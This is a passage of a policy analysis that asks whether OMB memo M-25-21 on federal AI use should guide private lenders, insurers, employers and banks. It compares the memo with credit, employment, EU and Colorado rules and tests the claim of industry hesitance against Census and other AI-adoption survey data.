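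For example, a lender's model might favor applicants who have been in the same job for many years. Even without using an applicant's sex, it could reject more women because more of them have taken time off to raise children. Under the effects test, the lender might have had to justify using that factor. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the provisions supporting claims under that test, effective 21 July 2026, but deliberate discrimination is still illegal.

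The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Opponents have sued, and the main question is whether the act itself allows claims based on effects. Written arguments will not finish until 12 January 2027. A lender that stops checking its model for unequal results now could regret it if the court rules against the bureau.

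Copying M-25-21 wouldn't help such a lender much. OMB tells agencies to look for unlawful discrimination, and the lawsuit is about what counts as unlawful. M-24-10 would have been a better guide, because its test for disparities didn't depend on what was illegal.

Lenders already have a stricter duty to give notice than federal agencies do under M-25-21. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the decision, so a bank that followed only M-25-21 would break the law if it rejected an applicant without giving reasons.

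On 12 May 2025, less than six weeks after M-25-21 appeared, the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how this duty applied to complex algorithms, according to the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Lenders still have to explain their decisions because the duty is in the act, but they have less official help in working out how.

PwC thought M-25-21 might signal the accountability that regulators would "begin to expect more broadly". In lending, federal regulators have since mostly moved the other way. Other industries could differ, but PwC's prediction should have been more likely to hold in lending than in most, because credit is among the interests OMB lists and banks already had staff to do the work.

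### Would a court use M-25-21?

A judge can treat a document as evidence of careful practice even if it doesn't legally bind the company. Someone harmed by a hospital's diagnostic software might argue that if the Department of Veterans Affairs has to test such software before using it, a careful private hospital would do the same. That argument seems fair, and M-25-21 makes it easier to show that testing is practical.

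The hospital could answer that the memo covers only agencies' own AI, and that OMB referred regulators to M-21-06 for everyone else's. The memo also has many qualifiers, so the hospital could dispute what was "feasible" or "appropriate". A court might well prefer evidence of what other hospitals do.

M-25-21 would be even less useful in many disputes over loans and jobs. Those cases usually depend on a particular statute with its own standard, rather than on whether the company took reasonable care in general. A lender can test a model thoroughly and still break the law by failing to explain a rejection.

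### Health insurers and private employers

Most of the law that applies to these companies was not written with AI in mind. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. It compared how often the documents covered 14 sectors with how vulnerable 272 experts thought each sector was to AI risks. The documents often covered public administration and national security. They covered finance and health care less, although the experts rated both as highly vulnerable.

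That fits the idea that the federal government has written more about its own AI than about the AI of banks and insurers, but it doesn't show that banks and insurers can use AI however they like. Hung and colleagues left out most general laws, and they note that these laws, sector rules, state measures or private standards may provide the protection. They also used a language model to score the documents, after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents, so small differences between sectors don't mean much.

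A health insurer might use AI to decide whether to pay for a scan. OMB presumes that AI used to control health insurance costs is high-impact, so a federal agency using AI in this way would normally have to follow the minimum practices. The insurer doesn't have to, at least for its own plans. If it also processes Medicare claims under a government contract, it may be using AI on an agency's behalf for that work, and could then have different duties for the same software in different parts of its business.

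The insurer's existing duties on appeals, though, are firmer than OMB's, which apply only "when appropriate". The Affordable Care Act requires most health plans to let patients appeal a denial within the company and, for many medical decisions, to an independent reviewer outside it. The memo's testing and monitoring practices could be more useful to the insurer, because they might prevent some wrongful denials before a sick person has to appeal.

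M-25-21 has even less bearing on a private employer that ranks job applicants with AI. The employment category that OMB presumes to be high-impact covers only federal employment, although OMB's definition of high-impact AI includes effects on access to employment in general. The main federal limit on the employer is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which applies whether a person or a program does the ranking.

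Title VII also treats unequal effects differently from the amended Regulation B. Congress wrote the effects test for employment into the statute in 1991. An applicant can challenge a neutral-looking hiring test that screens out far more of one group, and the employer must then show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. President Trump has told agencies to stop pursuing such cases where they can, but applicants can still sue. An employer that used M-25-21 as its standard and checked only for deliberate discrimination would be taking a serious legal risk.

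### High-impact, high-risk and consequential

PwC and Epstein Becker Green both found M-25-21's similarity to other AI laws reassuring. PwC compared it with the European Union's AI Act, and Epstein Becker Green compared it with state laws on private-sector AI. The comparison has some merit. Friedler and Selbst observe that OMB's single high-impact category resembles the EU's "high-risk" category because both combine safety with rights. A company with good records of what its AI does will find any of these laws easier to follow.

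But the labels don't cover the same uses. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, applied to AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance or health care. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so the comparison below uses the original text. It also uses the EU's act as adopted in 2024. The column for M-25-21 shows what would happen if a firm adopted OMB's definition.

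| Use | M-25-21 | EU AI Act (2024) | Colorado (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's model decides who gets a loan | High-impact | High-risk | High-risk |
| An insurer's tool decides whether to pay for a scan | High-impact | Lists risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, but not this | High-risk |
| An employer's tool ranks applicants and rejects the lowest | High-impact | High-risk | High-risk |
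| A bank's tool rejects loan applications it thinks are fraudulent | High-impact | Exempt from the credit category | High-risk |
| A tool summarizes a résumé that a recruiter also reads in full | Probably not high-impact | Probably high-risk | High-risk if it could change the outcome |

The EU and OMB differ most clearly on fraud detection. The EU lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use but exempts tools that detect financial fraud. OMB presumes that an agency's use of AI to detect fraud against government services is high-impact. An honest person whose loan application looks suspicious loses access to credit whether the tool is classed as fraud detection or credit assessment, so OMB's approach seems better here.

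OMB's definition is narrower than Colorado's original wording, and an AI tool that summarizes résumés shows the difference. A recruiter who reads the whole résumé can say that the summary was not a principal basis for the decision, which is roughly how the Office of Personnel Management interprets the test for federal hiring. Colorado's original wording covered AI that assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A company that hired in Colorado and used OMB's definition to sort its tools could have missed the résumé summarizer.

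Another difference is that M-25-21 puts the work on the agency using the AI, while the EU places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the company that supplies them. A vendor with customers in Europe therefore has a more direct reason to design its product around EU law than around the OMB memo. Even if vendors end up selling everyone the same product, federal practice may not have shaped its design.

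### The gap for generative AI in banks

M-25-21 may have its best chance of influencing banks in their use of generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The bank regulators' 2026 guidance excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to rely on their general risk management to choose suitable controls. A writer in American Banker complained that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

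Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarize applicants' account statements for its loan officers. One summary misreads a single large medical bill as a monthly debt, and the officer rejects the loan. The bank guidance doesn't cover the language model, but M-25-21 covers generative AI. A bank that used M-25-21 as a checklist would test the summaries on real statements, teach officers which errors to expect and let the applicant request a human review. The checklist would not include the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's requirement that the bank give the applicant the reasons for the rejection.

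That would be a sensible use of the memo and would take the bank little effort to try, but the opportunity may not last. In April 2026 the OCC announced that the three regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. If they then write their own guidance, banks will follow that instead.

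## The reported hesitance of industry

The prediction that firms would copy M-25-21 depends partly on the idea that they wanted federal direction. In its stronger form, the idea is that industry was holding back on AI because nobody knew what the government expected, and that OMB wrote the guidance to fix this. "Holding back" could mean at least four things:

- companies are slow to use AI in high-stakes work, such as deciding on loans or reading scans
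- companies use AI but put off managing its risks until they know what the federal government expects
- vendors don't want to sell AI on the government's terms
- agencies themselves are too cautious

A hospital group might let staff draft emails with a chatbot but refuse to let AI read scans, and have no written policy on either. In a survey that measured only whether organizations use AI, the group would count as an adopter, even though it has been slow to use AI for scans and to write a policy.

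### Where the claim comes from

OMB didn't cite hesitance in industry as a reason for either memo. In M-25-21, it complained of "bureaucratic bottlenecks" inside agencies and ordered AI strategies that address barriers to agencies' own use of AI. For barriers outside government, it only referred agencies to its 2020 memo, M-21-06.

M-25-22 is slightly more relevant because it deals with companies. OMB wanted agencies to write requirements that "make it easy for vendors" to offer advanced AI, but its aim was to get better products for the government. The memo doesn't address how a bank or hospital uses AI.

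The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the two memos criticizes the previous administration's "risk-averse approach" to AI in government, rather than caution in industry. In the accompanying release, Lynne Parker of the White House science office called the memos "much needed guidance on AI adoption and procurement". She went on to talk about efficient agencies and a competitive AI market, though a quick reader could take "much needed" to mean that industry needed the guidance.

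The idea that companies needed the guidance comes mostly from PwC, which wrote on 22 April 2025 that "many organizations" had been seeking clarification of federal expectations while sorting through differing state laws. PwC cited no survey and gave no number. It may well have heard this from clients, but companies that hire an adviser on AI risk are probably more worried than most. Seeking clarification also doesn't show that companies were holding back, since a bank can ask what its regulator expects and launch the product anyway.

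Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* reported different reactions that month. A trade association's policy chief asked officials to keep drawing on companies' expertise, and advocacy groups doubted that agencies would carry out the safeguards faithfully. Nobody quoted in the article said companies had been waiting for the memos before using AI.

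### The AI Action Plan's diagnosis

The best official support for the claim is in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. In a passage quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *America's AI Action Plan Emphasizes Governance and Risk Management* (2025), the administration wrote that the bottleneck was now "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organizations, rather than the supply of models and tools. The administration thought health care and other critical sectors were especially slow, which it attributed to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards".

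So the administration did believe that unclear standards were slowing some companies down. But it wrote this in July, more than three months after M-25-21, and in the present tense, which suggests that OMB had not already supplied the missing standards.

The plan's remedies were also different. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes proposals for sectors such as health care, energy and agriculture. According to Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, the proposals included new standards and sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision.

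HRPA, an association of human resources executives, concluded from the plan that employers still had to manage AI "without clear federal guidance". It had earlier asked the Biden administration to apply existing workplace laws to AI. M-25-21 doesn't meet that request, because it doesn't explain how any of those laws apply to private employers.

### How many companies use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best source on whether companies in general are holding back on AI. The bureau has no AI products or advice to sell. Its sample is about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups, with a different group answering every two weeks.

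In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses told the US Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% said so (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover "any business function", and the figure jumped to about 18%. The new wording caused that jump, so it isn't evidence that companies suddenly became less hesitant to use AI.

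Under the new wording, 19.8% of businesses were using AI in early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. By early October the national figure had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied charts the bureau's data.

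Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen (2026) compared three of them in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and concluded that they differ mostly because they count different things. If nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI and one firm with 910 employees does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work at a firm that does. The real economy is similarly lopsided, since firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers.

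Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and also got a high figure:

| Survey | Who answered | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, December 2025 | Businesses of all sizes, counted equally | 18% use AI | Census Bureau |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | 41% of workers use generative AI at work | Academic and Federal Reserve economists |
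| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior leaders of US firms, weighted by employment | 78% of workers are at firms that use AI | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta |
| *Firm Data on AI*, 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 69% of firms use AI | A British research council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs |

None of these surveys is perfect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted for its latest AI supplement replied, though that was still about 117,000. Executives may also feel pressure to say that they use AI. At a Richmond Fed (2026) discussion of why these surveys disagree, a speaker mentioned another that put AI use at 58%, based on about 750 respondents in a country with six million firms.

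The Census figures don't fit the Action Plan's description very well. Large organizations use AI more than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the bureau's October data and puts AI use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the rate was already between 50% and 60% last winter among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

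The administration could reply that big companies have adopted AI only superficially. That's plausible, since the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Finance doesn't fit well with the view that uncertainty about rules is the main obstacle. Few industries have more reason to worry about federal supervision, yet Allen found that financial firms' use of AI rose from roughly 7% to 17% in the year to September 2025, under the old question. But banks may have moved quickly because they already knew from the 2011 guidance on models what examiners would ask. If so, clear expectations do help, but these came from the banks' own supervisors.

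### High-stakes work

The Census survey counts a clinic as an AI user whether it uses a chatbot to write appointment reminders or AI to diagnose cancer, so it is a poor test of whether companies hold back from using AI where mistakes are serious.

The White House called health care especially slow to adopt AI, but Kent Applied found the sector slightly ahead of the average in the Census data, at 18.1% against 17.3% in November 2025 and 27.6% against 24.6% in early October 2026. The category includes social assistance and leaves out drug companies, which the government classes as manufacturers. Hospitals could still be very slow to use AI in diagnosis.

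Not much of what businesses commonly use AI for would be high-impact under OMB's definition. Among businesses that use AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 52% use it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. Most use it in three or fewer parts of the business. Where workers use generative AI, the most common task by far is writing or editing, at 85%.

We'd expect that pattern if companies were nervous about using AI for serious decisions, but also if they were simply starting with what is cheap and easy. A marketing team can try a chatbot in an afternoon, while a lender has to build and test a credit model. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. The survey also misses some older uses, since a bank may not think of the statistical model it has used for twenty years as AI.

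### Risk management

PwC's claim was mostly about how companies manage AI. Adoption surveys provide little evidence about that, because a company can use AI every day without testing it or training anyone.

The Census Bureau's supplement has some indirect evidence. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the state, where results closely track the national ones, 63% of businesses that use AI had made no operational changes to support it, and only 16% had trained their current staff. Employees may also be adopting AI faster than their employers, since 23.2% of businesses said their staff used AI for work, but only 18.9% said the business itself did.

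Many companies probably started using AI before they had much of a system for managing it, but that doesn't mean they were hesitant. A small shop that asks a chatbot for slogans may not need new procedures, and some companies may not have got around to setting them up. To support PwC's claim of hesitance, a survey would have to show that companies delayed testing, policies or oversight because they were unsure what the federal government wanted.

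### Vendors and agencies

The largest AI developers seemed eager to sell to the government in 2025. FedScoop reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI agreed to offer agencies their models for $1 or less over the following year. The more serious reluctance appeared in 2026, when vendors objected to GSA's draft contract terms, so the 2025 memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 can't have been a response to it. Small firms may have been reluctant all along, because they can't afford to give products away or hire people to deal with federal contracts.

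The caution OMB set out to reduce was inside agencies, and there is decent evidence that it existed. But in their 2025 plans, agencies mostly attributed their slow progress to poor data, old IT infrastructure, and a lack of money and skilled staff. The Department of Transportation blamed "structural impediments to execution". The Department of the Interior said the many meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion" among its staff. The Energy Department's complaint fits OMB's diagnosis best. It said employees couldn't get the latest tools because the services were still waiting for FedRAMP security authorization.

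M-25-21 may have added to the caution, although it was meant to speed up agencies' use of AI. FedScoop reported that the agencies OPM called "overly cautious" about AI in hiring were reacting to OMB's own high-impact category. OPM was trying to reassure them about the guidance.

### Why some companies don't use AI

The Census Bureau asked businesses that didn't plan to use AI in the next six months why not. They could give more than one reason. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, and the state's summary give these results:

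| Reason | Share of North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

About 56% of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI, including roughly 36% of all businesses in the state that also thought AI didn't apply to them. A business that sees no use for AI, such as a roofing company, isn't putting off adoption until OMB issues guidance.

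The state published only selected answers, and none of them is about regulation. The question also went only to businesses that had ruled out AI, and another 21% didn't know whether they would use it. A company waiting for clearer rules could easily be in that undecided group.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has better evidence for the claim. Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber told a House committee that about a third of small businesses that hadn't adopted generative AI cited regulatory uncertainty, Becknell reports in *Congress examines AI’s impact on small business growth*. Another third weren't sure how AI applied to them, and about one in five couldn't find trained workers.

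Crenshaw also said that 58% of small businesses already use generative AI, so a third of the rest is about 14% of all small businesses. Some of that 14% would presumably still hold back if the rules became clear, because they lack staff or a use for the technology. The Chamber also wants Congress to pass national rules, which gives it a reason to emphasize this problem.

In an August 2025 U.S. Chamber survey, 65% of small businesses worried that changing technology regulations would harm them, up 11 points in a year, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). The same share worried about complying with different states' laws, up 14 points. If the 65% and the 58% who use generative AI are shares of the same group of businesses, at least 23% of that group use it despite worrying about regulation.

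European data suggest that legal doubts matter more to companies that have looked closely at AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveyed firms with at least 10 employees that had considered AI and decided against it. In 2025, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% privacy, according to BCCI, Bulgaria's chamber of commerce. These firms fit the usual meaning of "hesitant" much better than firms that never considered AI. The share citing unclear legal consequences was about 53% in 2024, so it did not fall after the EU adopted a long and binding AI law, possibly because the law created as much uncertainty as it resolved.

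The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that British businesses most often cited a lack of need and limited skills as barriers to adopting AI. Fewer cited unclear regulation, though it was among the more serious barriers, behind ethical concerns and high costs.

Doubt about the benefits probably also explains a good deal of the hesitance. About nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. A cautious manager who hears this from competitors has good reason to wait, whatever the government does.

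### Could M-25-21 have removed the cause?

M-25-21 doesn't address most of these reasons for hesitance. OMB can't make AI useful to a business that has no need for it, and the memo doesn't give private companies staff, money or training.

The guidance could help some companies that don't know where to begin. If a hospital's lawyers keep blocking a scheduling tool because nobody can say what responsible use looks like, the hospital can show them the seven minimum practices. But a company that only wanted a federal checklist already had NIST's framework.

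M-25-21 does much less for a company worried about liability, because it gives private companies that follow it no protection from lawsuits. It also does not change state law, so the differences between states that PwC and the Chamber both complained about remain. An employer subject to five different state laws on AI in hiring must still follow all five. Only Congress, the courts, or the states themselves could change that.

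### What changed after April 2025

If companies had been waiting for OMB's guidance, AI use should have risen faster than expected once it came out. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of businesses told the Census Bureau they planned to be using AI within six months. Allen found that actual use was in line with that expectation by the end of June. Growth had slowed in the second quarter, which began two days before OMB issued the memo.

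Three months is a short time for a company to read a memo, choose a tool and start using it, so this doesn't rule out a slower effect. AI adoption among small businesses did speed up later. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025) reported that AI use among firms with fewer than 250 employees had risen to 8.8%, from about 6.3% six months before September 2025. But AI use had been rising since 2023, and people who run small businesses are among the least likely to have read guidance for federal agencies.

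The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025, which makes longer comparisons difficult. Under the new question, use rose by about seven percentage points over the next eleven months. During that time, bank regulators left generative AI out of their new guidance, so banks, at least, were adopting AI without the federal direction they were supposedly waiting for. Lighter supervision may have encouraged some of them.

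National totals can't separate the effect of M-25-21 from the effects of better models, lower prices and competitors who had already started using AI. A better test would compare similar companies that had and hadn't heard of the memo, or ask recent adopters what changed their minds.
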